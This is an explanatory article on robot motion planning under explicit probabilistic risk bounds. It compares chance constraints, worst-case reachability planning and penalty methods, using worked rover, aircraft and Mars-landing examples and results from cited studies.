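# Explicit Probabilistic Risk Bounds in Robotic Mission Planning

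## What does it mean to plan with a bound on the probability of failure?

Planning with a risk bound means giving a robot a goal and a limit on its probability of failure. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2013) gives a typical example, the command to "go to A through B within 30 minutes" with less than a 0.001% probability of failure. The planning software, which works out the robot's route and timetable, must find the most efficient plan that reaches A on time and stays under the limit.

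Engineers have proposed such planners for aircraft, spacecraft, planetary rovers, underwater vehicles and cars. Wind, loose ground or an inaccurate position estimate can push any of them further off course than its designers allowed for. Risk therefore usually can't be eliminated, as Ono and colleagues point out for their example, a small self-flying passenger aircraft. Its passengers have to accept some risk, and they should be able to set how much.

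Risk here means the probability that a defined failure occurs during a defined period. It does not include severity, which is how bad the failure would be. The risk bound, written Δ (delta), is the largest risk the user allows.

### What the planner works from

The passenger in the example wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford, in Massachusetts, spend five to ten minutes over a scenic area on the way, and keep clear of a no-fly zone and a storm. The planner needs these goals and their deadlines, and a cost to minimise, such as fuel or flying time. It also needs the aircraft's present position and velocity. Noisy sensors supply these, so they enter as a probability distribution: a best estimate with a spread around it. The last input is a model of motion, which predicts the next state from the present one:

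next state = A × (present state) + B × (control input) + w

The matrices A and B describe how the aircraft coasts and how it responds to its controls. The term w is a random disturbance, such as turbulence, with a new value at every time step drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Because the disturbances accumulate, the spread around the predicted position grows the further ahead the planner looks. The spread can level off with feedback, where the autopilot steers back towards the planned path in proportion to its error. Risk therefore depends on both the route and the controller, and the same route is riskier with an autopilot that corrects errors more weakly.

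A planner that leaves out w produces fragile plans because the optimisation removes any margin that would lengthen the path. The shortest path around a no-fly zone touches its corner, where a symmetric sideways error puts the vehicle on the wrong side half the time. Ono and colleagues simulated ten million runs of such a plan on a map with obstacles and two waypoints, and the vehicle hit an obstacle in 94.1% of them. Under bounds of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, their planner kept progressively wider margins, and the simulated failure rates were 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%.

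### Chance constraints, single and joint

The mathematical form of such a limit is older than its use in robots. An ordinary constraint in an optimisation problem simply has to hold. A chance constraint has to hold with at least a stated probability:

Pr(the constraint holds) ≥ 1 − Δ

Charnes and Cooper (1959) introduced the term "chance constraint" in operations research in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. The idea grew out of the problem of scheduling heating oil production under uncertain weather and demand, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) had studied in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. A refinery can't guarantee that it will meet demand in every possible winter, but it can plan to meet demand in 99 winters out of 100. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe a chance constraint as a compromise with the requirement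 that the constraint hold for every value of the uncertain data. Worst-case planning keeps that stricter requirement, which can be too costly or impossible to meet.

A robot has many constraints to satisfy, one for each hazard at each moment, and its owner wants all of them to hold. A joint chance constraint covers them together:

Pr(safe at step 1 and at step 2 and … and at step N) ≥ 1 − Δ

The distinction is nearly as old as the method. In a footnote to *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, Hillier (1966) remarked that a single probability for all the constraints together may be more suitable when the uncertainties are strongly dependent, "albeit less tractable". It is less tractable because that probability is an integral over the robot's positions at all steps jointly, which has no closed formula.

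Planners often avoid computing the integral by using Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their individual probabilities.

Pr(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_N) ≤ Pr(E₁) + Pr(E₂) + … + Pr(E_N)

The inequality holds no matter how the events depend on one another. So if the risks at the individual steps add up to at most Δ, the risk of the whole plan is also at most Δ. The planner can then handle each step separately, using one distance and one bell curve. It still has to decide how to divide Δ among the steps, which is called risk allocation. The simplest way is to divide it equally.

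### A rover beside a cliff

Suppose a rover has to drive past a cliff. At the closest point its sideways position error is Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m. Treat the rover as a point, and let m be the margin between its planned path and the edge. The rover goes over if its error towards the cliff exceeds m. A bound on the risk of this one pass then becomes a plain distance:

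m = z × σ

where z is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error exceeds with probability Δ. For a risk of 1%, z is 2.33 and the margin is 1.16 m. For 0.1% the margin is 1.55 m, and for one in a million it is 2.38 m. Once the planner has this distance, no probability is left in the problem. It shifts the cliff edge inwards by m and looks for the cheapest path that stays clear of the shifted edge. Ono and colleagues make the same conversion for every straight edge of every obstacle. Safety looks cheap on these figures, since a risk ten thousand times smaller costs only about twice the margin.

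If the mission includes ten such passes and has an overall risk bound of 1%, dividing the risk equally allows each pass 0.1%, which requires a margin of 1.55 m. If the planner instead allowed each pass a 1% risk, a margin of 1.16 m would be enough, but the risk for the whole mission could be as high as 10%.

How close the mission's risk comes to 10% depends on how the errors are related. If the errors are independent from pass to pass, the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the rover carries the same position error through all ten passes, with the cliff always on the same side, it either falls on the first pass or never falls, and the risk is 1%. Boole's inequality gives a valid upper bound in both cases, but with the shared error it makes the rover more cautious than necessary. If the user allows a 1% risk for the mission, the rover keeps 1.55 m from the edge when 1.16 m would satisfy the bound,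 and its actual risk is 0.1%. The gap between the allowed risk and the actual risk is the plan's conservatism.

### Which failure, over what period, on whose probabilities

An instruction to keep the risk under 1% is incomplete unless it specifies the type of failure, the period covered and the assumed errors, because each of these can change the plan. For the rover, a usable instruction would be to allow at most a 1% chance of going over an edge during the whole ten-pass mission, assuming Gaussian sideways errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

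The meaning of a bound on the probability of failure depends on what counts as failure. In the flight scenarios of Ono and colleagues, a single plan has separate bounds: 10% on missing the correct runways at take-off and landing, 10% on missing the scenic area, and 0.01% on entering a no-fly zone. "The probability of failure" could mean any of these, or the probability of at least one failure, which Boole's inequality bounds at 20.01%. In one scenario, the planner reduced the simulated risk of entering a no-fly zone from 37% to about 0.003%, while a rough proxy for fuel use rose from 24.2 to 27.5 units. The same plan had a 9% chance of missing a runway requirement. How alarming that is depends on whether the aircraft would go around again or crash, and a bound on probability does not distinguish the two.

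The period a bound covers matters just as much. A rover that accepts an independent 1% risk on every daily drive has slightly worse than even odds of surviving ten weeks. Published planners use the symbol Δ for bounds with different scopes. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (Frey, Steiner and How, 2020) uses Δ to limit the probability of failure over the whole planning horizon. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026), on robot arms, uses Δ to define the set of positions at which the probability of collision is acceptable. A 1% limit at each position is a much weaker guarantee than a 1% limit for the whole movement, unless something else links the risks at different positions.

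Even with the period settled, the computed risk depends on how finely the planner divides it. Ono and colleagues check safety only at discrete time steps. In their flight scenarios a step lasts 60 seconds and the speed limit is 250 m/s, so an aircraft at full speed would cover 15 km between checks. One path plotted on their obstacle map appears to cut across an obstacle for this reason. They say a known method of tightening the constraints can fix this.

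Shorter time steps catch such corner-cutting but make the planner overestimate the risk. A vehicle that strays into an obstacle is usually still inside it at the next step, so the sum in Boole's inequality counts the same accident several times, as Frey and colleagues explain. In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) simulated a robot tracking a path with about a hundred waypoints. The true collision probability was about 1%, but the sum over waypoints was about 23%. Adding waypoints makes the sum grow without limit, whatever the true risk, until no path can satisfy the bound.

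Ono and colleagues expected this conservatism to be slight in practice, reasoning that a collision at one step does not usually imply a collision at another. That is plausible for steps a minute apart but false for steps a fraction of a second apart. Dividing the risk bound equally adds to the conservatism, because each check's share shrinks as the planner adds checks. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on online motion planning, explains that with m obstacles and H time steps, each check receives Δ divided by mH. With twenty obstacles and fifty steps, a 1% bound becomes 0.001% per check, which would require a margin of 2.13 m at the cliff. The extra metre hardly matters on open ground, but in a narrow passage it can rule out the only route.

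The right way to combine the risks of individual steps depends on the hazards, so choosing a step length is not enough to define the risk of a path. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, argue that the probability of collision along a path has no single definition until someone specifies how the hazards at different points interact. In a mine with falling debris, each moment adds a new chance of being hit, even if the robot stands still. A boat in a minefield runs a risk only in water it has not yet crossed. For a warehouse robot near a pillar of uncertain position, the only unknown is where the pillar is, and that stays fixed for the whole trip. The same path, with the same uncertainty at each point, has a different collision probability in each case.

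That leaves the source of the probabilities. The cliff example simply posits a bell curve and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the planner of Ono and colleagues likewise takes the size of the disturbances as given. Their simulated failure rates agree closely with their bounds, but the simulations test the plans against modelled disturbances. The agreement confirms the arithmetic and says little about real turbulence. Small errors in the model matter most where the bound is tightest, as the rover shows:

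| Intended risk per pass | Margin for a Gaussian error, σ = 0.5 m | Actual risk at that margin if σ is 0.6 m | Margin that suffices for an error of any shape, σ = 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.16 m | 2.6% | 4.97 m |
| 0.1% | 1.55 m | 0.5% | 15.8 m |
| 1 in a million | 2.38 m | 37 in a million | 500 m |

The last column uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality, which requires only the mean and standard deviation. Hillier suggested it in 1966 for cases where the shape of the distribution is unknown, but warned that the resulting margin would usually be far larger than necessary because it allows for the worst possible shape. The robot-arm planner of 2026 also uses this inequality. A rover driver who knows only the standard deviation of the errors cannot justify claiming a one-in-a-million risk at 2.38 m. Nearly all of the difference between 2.38 m and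 500 m comes from assuming that the error is Gaussian.

Much recent work tries to assume less than a full Gaussian model without needing margins that large. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) does not assume a known disturbance distribution. It computes a worst-case collision probability from samples and becomes less conservative as the samples accumulate. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) keeps the chance constraint when the planner has only an approximate model of the robot's unknown dynamics.

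## Why not plan for the worst case?

Worst-case planning, also called robust planning, does not need the probability distribution that every margin at the cliff depended on. Instead, the designer states how large each disturbance can be, and the planner looks for a plan that succeeds against every disturbance within those limits, however unlikely. If it finds one and the limits are correct, the risk is zero.

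### From a set of disturbances to a safe plan

The designer specifies a disturbance set, such as "the rover may slip sideways by up to 0.1 m per step, in either direction". The planner then uses reachability analysis to calculate a reachable set for each step, which contains every state the robot could be in at that moment. It starts with every state the robot may be in now, moves each one forward one step with the motion model, and applies every possible disturbance to get the next reachable set. It repeats this calculation up to the end of the plan. A plan is acceptable only if none of its reachable sets touches a hazard.

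The same calculation works for other road users, with their steering and braking in place of the disturbance. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use it in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* to predict where human-driven cars might go. The exact sets soon take awkward shapes, so the researchers enclose each one in a slightly oversized ellipsoid that is quick to compute. These sets grow fast, since a car that can brake or accelerate at up to 3 m/s² could be 1.5 m from its expected position after one second and 24 m from it after four.

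Feedback can stop the error from growing indefinitely. Suppose the rover measures its sideways error and corrects a fifth of it at each step, while the ground adds a slip of up to 0.1 m. The error can never exceed 0.5 m, because at that distance the correction cancels the largest slip. The planner can draw a tube of radius 0.5 m around the intended path and keep it clear of obstacles. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) contrasts tubes with min–max control, which optimises the robot's inputs directly against the worst sequence of disturbances. For robot arms, *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025) reports that a flexible tube tolerated more than three times as much uncertainty as a rigid one, although the arm still took longer to reach its goal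 as the assumed uncertainty grew.

Worst-case planning is attractive because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or whether they are independent, and there is no risk to allocate among the steps. It also suits disturbances that an opponent chooses, where a probability distribution may mean very little. The computation no longer has to be done in advance. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed outer limits on the reachable sets while the robot is moving. The method cut safety violations by over 99% in a racing simulation, and a model racing car drove without crashing.

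According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the worst-case guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed bounds and the model and error analysis are valid. Real robots can violate all of these conditions. In *Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a wheeled robot drove through narrow corridors for over four minutes under a worst-case controller. It still violated its distance constraints, though less often and less severely than under an ordinary controller.

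### A hundred small errors

Some disturbances have no worst case. A Gaussian error has no upper limit, so after one step the reachable set covers the entire map and every plan fails a worst-case test.

Bounded disturbances cause a different problem, because their bounds add up. Suppose a rover drives 100 steps without being able to measure its sideways position, and each step adds an error of up to 0.1 m to either side. If every error is as large as possible and in the same direction, the rover ends up 10 m off course, so a worst-case planner must keep it at least 10 m from the cliff.

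If the errors are independent and every value between −0.1 m and 0.1 m is equally likely, most of the errors cancel. Each error has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3 m, and the sum of a hundred has a standard deviation ten times that, or 0.58 m. If we approximate the sum as Gaussian, the rover has a one-in-a-million chance of drifting more than 4.75 standard deviations, or about 2.7 m, in a given direction. The chance of drifting more than 9 m in that direction is below 1 in 10⁸⁸. The worst-case planner allows for the full 10 m, so it gives up more than seven metres of ground to guard against drifts that have less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

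A sceptic may distrust a bell curve that far into its tail. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation. It requires only that the errors be independent, have mean zero and stay within their limits, and it holds for any shape of distribution. For this rover it gives

Pr(drift ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (100 × 0.2²)) = exp(−t²/2)

where 0.2 m is the full width of the range of each error. Setting the right-hand side to one in a million gives t = 5.3 m. That is nearly twice the Gaussian figure but still only about half the worst case. The advantage also widens with distance, since the worst case grows in proportion to the number of steps and the other two figures grow with its square root. Over 400 steps the worst case is 40 m and Hoeffding's bound is 10.5 m.

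The drift is smaller than the worst case mainly because the errors are assumed to be independent. A wheel slightly smaller than its specification, or a steady side slope, causes an error in the same direction at every step. If that error is a constant 0.1 m per step, the drift is 10 m again.

| What the planner assumes about the 100 errors | Drift to allow for |
|---|---|
| Each is at most 0.1 m, nothing more | 10 m (never exceeded) |
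| Independent, mean zero, any shape | 5.3 m (at most one in a million) |
| Independent and uniform | 2.7 m (about one in a million) |
| Uniform, but each value lasts for ten steps | 7.7 m (one in a million) |
| Uniform, but one value lasts for the whole drive | 10 m (one in a million) |

A chance-constrained planner that correctly modeled a constant error would keep almost the same distance as the worst-case planner. But a planner that wrongly treats errors as independent can severely underestimate the risk. If a single unknown error, uniform between −0.1 m and 0.1 m, lasts for the whole drive, the risk with a margin of 2.7 m is about 36%, while the planner computes one in a million. Correlation does not affect the worst-case margin. Every risk bound is vulnerable to wrong distributions, and mistakes about correlation are especially harmful.

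The margin saved by using a probabilistic bound instead of the worst case also depends on how many errors can accumulate. For the rover with feedback, the worst-case error was 0.5 m. If the slips are independent and uniformly distributed, the error exceeded with a probability of one in a million is just under 0.4 m. Only the last few slips affect the rover's error at any moment, so little cancelling occurs, and the simpler worst-case guarantee requires about 10 cm more margin.

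### The freezing robot

Too much caution can stop a robot altogether. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner classifies every way forward through a sufficiently complicated crowd as unsafe. The robot then halts or makes needless evasive moves, even though a usable path typically exists.

A simple predictor assumes that each pedestrian keeps walking at the present velocity, apart from random accelerations. With no new measurements, the spread of predicted positions widens at every step until the predictions for a few people block the whole room. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this an uncertainty explosion. The effect is more severe in worst-case planning. A pedestrian who can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a circle 12 m across after four seconds, and the planner must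 treat every part of that circle alike, however unlikely the pedestrian is to go there.

Yet Trautman and Krause concluded that predictive uncertainty has little to do with freezing. In the full argument, Trautman assumes that people's paths are fixed and that the planner knows them perfectly. Each extra person in a room of fixed size still takes up some of the free space, so the cost of the robot's best path rises without limit as people are added. People who walk shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, however precisely the robot can predict their movements. Uncertainty about those movements makes the problem worse. Better prediction therefore helps in sparse crowds but does not prevent freezing in dense ones.

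The planner lacks a model of cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, and a planner that treats them as moving obstacles can't predict the gap that will open when the robot approaches. Trautman's solution predicts the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together. It multiplies their separate predictions by a factor that is close to one when two of them are far apart and smaller when they are close, so combinations of paths in which everyone gives way a little become the most probable. Trautman tested this and other planners over 488 runs in a university dining hall. The most developed cooperative version performed comparably with human operators at nearly one person per square metre, and a planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

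The planner in Trautman's analysis minimises an expected cost made up of path length and collision penalties. It has no disturbance set or risk bound, so freezing is not unique to worst-case planning. A chance constraint does not prevent freezing either, because the margin grows with the standard deviation, as at the cliff, and a poor predictor makes it very large. If the estimate of a pedestrian's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the predicted position has one of 2 m after four seconds, and a 1% bound then requires 4.7 m of clearance, which few corridors are wide enough to provide.

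Cars can freeze in the same way. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while another car went straight on or turned. One of their planners had a chance constraint of 99% at every time step. In 100 trials it crossed safely 58 times, collided 10 times and did neither 32 times. It did worst in the 37 trials where the other car turned left, crossing safely in 6, colliding in 6 and doing neither in 25. The uncertainty had accumulated until the required clearance was wider than the lane, and the planner could not find a solution. A planner that ignored the uncertainty crossed safely 64 times but collided 36 times.

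The ten collisions are weaker evidence against chance constraints than they look. Xu and colleagues attribute them mainly to the car repeating its last workable control input when the planner found no solution. If the car had braked instead, some of these trials might have ended with it frozen rather than in a collision. The experiment does show that a risk bound can be impossible to satisfy, and that the designer then needs a separate rule for what the robot should do.

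### Choosing the set

Defenders of worst-case planning can fairly object that it does not require an unrealistic disturbance set. Pedestrians rarely sprint sideways, and a designer who has observed a few thousand of them can set the limits accordingly. *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) notes that other methods often assume known and sometimes unrealistic bounds, and offers a design procedure meant to relax such assumptions.

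Yang and colleagues show that a car can travel faster when its planner learns how another driver behaves instead of assuming the worst case. Their planner starts with a deliberately small estimate of how sharply the other driver accelerates or steers, and enlarges it whenever the driver exceeds it. They compared this with a fixed worst-case limit of 3 m/s² in a simulation, based on recorded motorway traffic, in which another car cuts in. Neither version collided in 33 runs. With the fixed limit, the car averaged 15.8 m/s and stayed at least 6.5 m from its neighbours. With the learned estimate, it averaged 19.3 m/s and came as close as 1.5 m. A version that relied on a single prediction collided in 27% of runs. No collisions in 33 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of several per cent, so the evidence for the gain in speed is stronger than the evidence that the first two versions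 are equally safe.

Yang and colleagues used judgements about probability to decide which cases to plan for. They define the learned set as the inputs that the other driver is "likely to execute", and they enclose each car's measured position in a region of three standard deviations, which leaves out about 1.1% of cases for a Gaussian position in two dimensions. Their safety proof also holds only while the driver stays within the learned set. An unprecedented swerve falls outside the set, which grows only after the swerve has begun.

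A worst-case set can correspond to an exact probability. Suppose a designer cuts off a Gaussian disturbance at three standard deviations and plans for the worst case within that limit. Each step then has a 0.27% chance of a disturbance outside the set. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one is 24%. The plan may survive such a disturbance, but the guarantee no longer applies. To cover 99% of such missions, the designer would have to raise the cutoff to about 3.9 standard deviations, which amounts to choosing a risk bound of 1%.

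A worst-case planner for the drifting rover could guard against every error sequence that adds up to less than 5.3 m, and it would then keep the same margin as the planner with a one-in-a-million bound. But the 5.3 m limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality and a decision about acceptable risk, not from any property of the wheels or the ground.

Designers can justify some limits by mechanics or convention, without counting how often anything happens. A motor has a maximum torque, and a parked lorry can't move sideways. Mars rovers check the worst-case placement of their wheels on mapped terrain, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, derives safe distances from assumptions about how other drivers can reasonably behave. The map could still be wrong, or a driver could break the rules, but these are errors in the model, and the model behind an explicit risk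 bound can be wrong too.

So the objection that every disturbance set conceals a probability goes too far, though it is right about disturbances with no natural limit, such as gusts, sensor noise and much human behaviour. For these, an explicit risk bound gives others a number they can see and dispute. It can also account for how likely different disturbances within the set are. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* criticises bounded-disturbance planners for ignoring how unlikely the extremes are. Choosing better limits doesn't remove that problem, which arose in the drift example even though 0.1 m per step was exactly the right limit.

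### Planners that combine the two

Many recent planners use worst-case reasoning for one part of the problem and probabilities for another. One approach is to back up a probabilistic plan with a worst-case one. Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, regard a chance constraint alone as unacceptable for a car because it permits some violations. Their planner first uses a chance constraint to compute an efficient, optimistic plan. Before the car carries out the first step, the planner checks that the car would still have a safe backup trajectory afterwards, one that avoids everywhere the other vehicles could reach. If it would not, the car follows a backup instead.

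*Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Jacumet and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea from driving to a general class of linear systems with bounded disturbances, and reports advantages over both purely worst-case and purely probabilistic controllers in a numerical simulation. In both designs, the safety guarantee comes entirely from the backup and covers only disturbances in the assumed set. The chance constraint mainly affects how efficiently the robot moves.

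*RADIUS* (Liu, Adu and colleagues, 2023), a planner designed for uncertain obstacles, keeps the user's risk bound as the safety requirement. It uses reachability analysis to determine in advance where the robot could go under each manoeuvre. While driving, it computes an upper limit on the probability that an obstacle is in that region, and chooses a manoeuvre whose limit is below the user's threshold. This division makes sense where engineers know their own vehicle much better than they know the traffic around it.

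A planner can also assume the worst case about the probabilities themselves. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) describes distributionally robust optimisation, in which the planner considers a set of plausible distributions and satisfies its constraints under the worst of them. This protects against assuming the wrong bell curve without treating every conceivable disturbance as equally important. The designer still has to draw a line somewhere, now by choosing the size of the set. Even *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, which learns such sets from recorded trajectories, assumes that the designer knows the limits of the disturbances.

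Other designs keep the strict constraints and use probabilities only to plan more efficiently within them. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) plans a tree of trajectories, whereas min–max control chooses one sequence of actions for every possible outcome. It requires its constraints to hold even in the worst case, but uses probabilistic information to make the plan less conservative.

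Xu and colleagues built a different planner for the junction, which first estimates the probability of a collision if the other car makes its most likely manoeuvre. If that probability is at most 1%, the planner can use the whole lane. If it is higher, the planner closes off the area the other car would sweep over and stops short of it. The remaining space always contains a simple path, so the planner always has a solution. It crossed safely in all 100 simulated trials, taking 11.9 seconds on average, the same as the chance-constrained planner in the trials that planner completed.

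Both planners used the same predictions and the same 1% threshold, so the result suggests that the chance-constrained planner froze because of where it applied the probability. The result doesn't settle the choice between risk bounds and worst-case planning, because Xu and colleagues didn't test a worst-case planner and Yang and colleagues didn't test a chance-constrained one.

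## Why not put a large penalty on failure instead of a bound?

A designer can also give failure a price and let the planner weigh it against the other costs of a plan, as Trautman's crowd planner did with collisions. This is the penalty method. If a plan has expected cost C and risk r, the planner minimises

C + λ × r

where λ (lambda) is the price of one failure in the same units as C, such as euros or metres driven. The method needs no limit on risk. If the price is right, the planner buys extra safety as long as it is worth more than it costs.

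### Two routes and a price

Suppose a rover can reach its goal by route A, which is 100 m long and carries a 2% risk of failure, or by route B, which is 120 m long and carries a 0.1% risk. With a failure penalty of λ metres, the planner compares 100 + 0.02λ with 120 + 0.001λ. It takes B only if λ is above 20/0.019, or about 1,053 m. A 1% risk bound also leads to B, without anyone having to choose λ.

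A team that values its rover at far more than a kilometre of driving may find that a penalty and a bound select the same route at one site but different routes at another. Suppose the team sets the penalty at 5,000 m, and at the next site the short route is 100 m with a 5% risk while the safe one is 400 m with a 0.1% risk. The penalty adds 250 m to the short route and 5 m to the safe one, for totals of 350 m and 405 m, so the planner takes the short route and accepts the 5% risk. Because a fixed penalty keeps the exchange rate between distance and risk constant, the accepted risk varies from site to site. A fixed bound caps that risk by letting the exchange rate vary.

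Raising the penalty makes the rover safer everywhere, even where a small reduction in risk requires a long detour. With a penalty of a million metres per failure, the planner would accept an extra 900 m of driving to cut a risk from 0.1% to 0.001%. If the penalty is infinite, every plan with any risk has an infinite expected cost, so the planner can't rank those plans. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram (2012), in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, used an infinite penalty for failure in a study of a Mars rover concept. They had to average the driving distance over successful landings only and limit the probability of failure with a separate threshold.

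### Finding the penalty that meets the bound

An announcement in NASA Tech Briefs (2013) describes the usual penalty on failure states as "arbitrary" and unable to bound the probability of mission failure explicitly. It introduces a planner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that takes a risk bound from the user and calculates the penalty itself. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) gives the full method.

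Dynamic programming finds a policy by working backwards from the end of the mission. For every state the robot could be in at the last step, it records the cost of ending there. One step earlier, it tries each action from each state, averages the recorded costs over the possible disturbances, and keeps the action with the lowest average. Repeating this back to the start produces a table of the best action for every state at every step, so a spacecraft with a slow computer can look up its actions.

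The calculation works because the total cost is a sum of costs for single steps. A joint chance constraint is not a sum, since the safety of a mission depends on all its steps together. Ono and colleagues therefore define an indicator variable Iₖ, which is 1 if the robot is in a forbidden state at step k and 0 otherwise. Its average value is the probability of being in a forbidden state at that step. By Boole's inequality, the policy satisfies the joint chance constraint if

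E[I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N] ≤ Δ

where E stands for the average over all disturbances. The constraint is now a sum over steps, like the cost, so the planner can combine the two in a Lagrangian. This is a standard device that replaces a constraint with a charge, called a multiplier, on whatever the constraint limits:

E[total cost + λ(I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N)] − λΔ

For a fixed λ the last term is a constant, and minimising the rest is the penalty method, with a charge of λ for every step in a forbidden state. The backward recursion is

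J_N(x) = g_N(x) + λI_N(x)

Jₖ(x) = min over u of E[gₖ(x, u) + λIₖ(x) + Jₖ₊₁(next state)]

Here x is the state, u is the control input, g is the ordinary cost of a step, and Jₖ(x) is the lowest expected total from state x at step k to the end. (There is no charge at step 0, where the state is given.)

A second backward pass adds up the indicators under the resulting policy, which gives an upper limit on its risk. Raising λ never raises this limit, so the planner can search for the λ at which the limit equals Δ. It first tries λ = 0, in case the policy found without a penalty is already safe enough. It then computes the lowest risk that any policy could achieve, and reports that the problem has no solution if that risk exceeds Δ. Otherwise, it starts with one penalty that is too low and one that is high enough, and narrows the range between them with Brent's method, a standard root-finding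 algorithm. Each trial value requires a new backward recursion, and 10 to 30 trials are typically enough. The planner returns the policy for the higher of the two final penalties, which always meets the bound.

### What the bounds cost in simulation

Ono and colleagues first tested the planner on a vehicle crossing a grid of 100 by 100 cells in 50 steps. On one map, a 10% bound sent it through a narrow gap between obstacles. Bounds of 1% and 0.1% sent it through a wider gap, and a 0.01% bound produced a longer path still. On another map, with five randomly placed obstacles, they simulated 10,000 runs under each of three bounds:

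| Risk bound | Simulated failure rate | Planner's computed upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

The conservatism is small, and Boole's inequality accounts for only part of it. The last row is based on about six failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.13%. The simulated disturbances also came from the planner's own model, as in the earlier flight scenarios.

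The Mars test used real terrain from the East Margaritifer site, a 2 km by 2 km square divided into four million cells. The lander corrects its course three times on the way down, by up to 3,000 m, 20 m and 6 m, and a random error follows each correction. The planner tries to minimize the distance the rover must then drive to visit a set number of science targets.

| Risk bound | Multiplier λ | Computed risk | Expected driving |
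|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 m | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 m | 0.016% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 m | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

Making the landing about a hundred times safer added less than 8 m to the expected drive. That figure probably overstates the extra distance, because the paper's map of final costs gives forbidden ground a flat value of λ, apparently with no driving distance added. A crash therefore counts as a drive of zero metres and lowers the average. Dividing by the probability of a safe landing gives an average drive for surviving rovers of about 644.2 m under the 1% bound and 645.6 m under the 0.01% bound.

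The multipliers look so low for a Mars rover for the same reason. A crash adds a penalty of 725 m but removes a drive of about 640 m. If a designer had chosen a penalty of 600 m by hand, crashing would have scored better than landing. The size of a penalty therefore means little until the designer has checked what else the planner stops counting after a failure.

A fixed bound also makes it easier to compare mission designs at a similar level of risk. In a simulated Moon landing with a 10% bound, Ono and colleagues gave the spacecraft either 10 or 100 days for the journey. The longer journey allowed a steeper arrival, which shrank the area where the lander might come down and cut the expected drive from 676.5 m to 648.5 m. With a fixed penalty, the risk might have changed as well, and the designers would have had to judge both changes together.

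### When no penalty gives the right plan

The Mars planner's risk under the 0.1% bound was only 0.016% because the best landing target jumped as the penalty on failure increased. With a penalty below about 800 m, the planner aimed near a target labelled D, which had a short drive but many obstacles. Above 800 m, it aimed near target E, which had a longer drive but clearer ground. The risk dropped abruptly at the switch, and no penalty produced a risk of 0.1%.

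Suppose the rover has a third route, C, which is 115 m long and has a 0.9% risk. Under a 1% bound, C is the shortest acceptable route, but no penalty selects it. At a penalty of 1,053 m, A and B tie at a total of about 121 m, while C comes to 124.5 m. A has the lowest total at lower penalties, and B has the lowest at higher ones. A planner that searches over penalties will therefore settle on B, and the rover will drive 5 m further than it needs to.

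Mathematicians call the underlying mismatch a duality gap. Here, the Lagrangian's best value is 110.5 m, while the best acceptable route is 115 m. *Position* (2025), a paper on training neural networks under constraints, uses a similar example to argue against fixed penalties. Every penalty in its example produces a solution that either breaks the constraint or satisfies it by more than necessary and so does worse on the objective.

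In the Mars landing, the gap hardly mattered. Ono and colleagues derived a limit on how much worse their answer can be than the best one. For the 0.1% bound, that limit was 0.67 m of driving. They also ran 100 simplified landings in which they could find the true optimum by trying every target. The planner found it in 24 and stayed within the computed limit in the rest. Gaps should be larger where a robot has only a few very different options, as with the three routes.

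### Letting a coin choose

If the planner may choose at random, it can have the rover take A about 47% of the time and B otherwise. The overall risk is then 1% and the expected distance is 110.5 m, which beats C.

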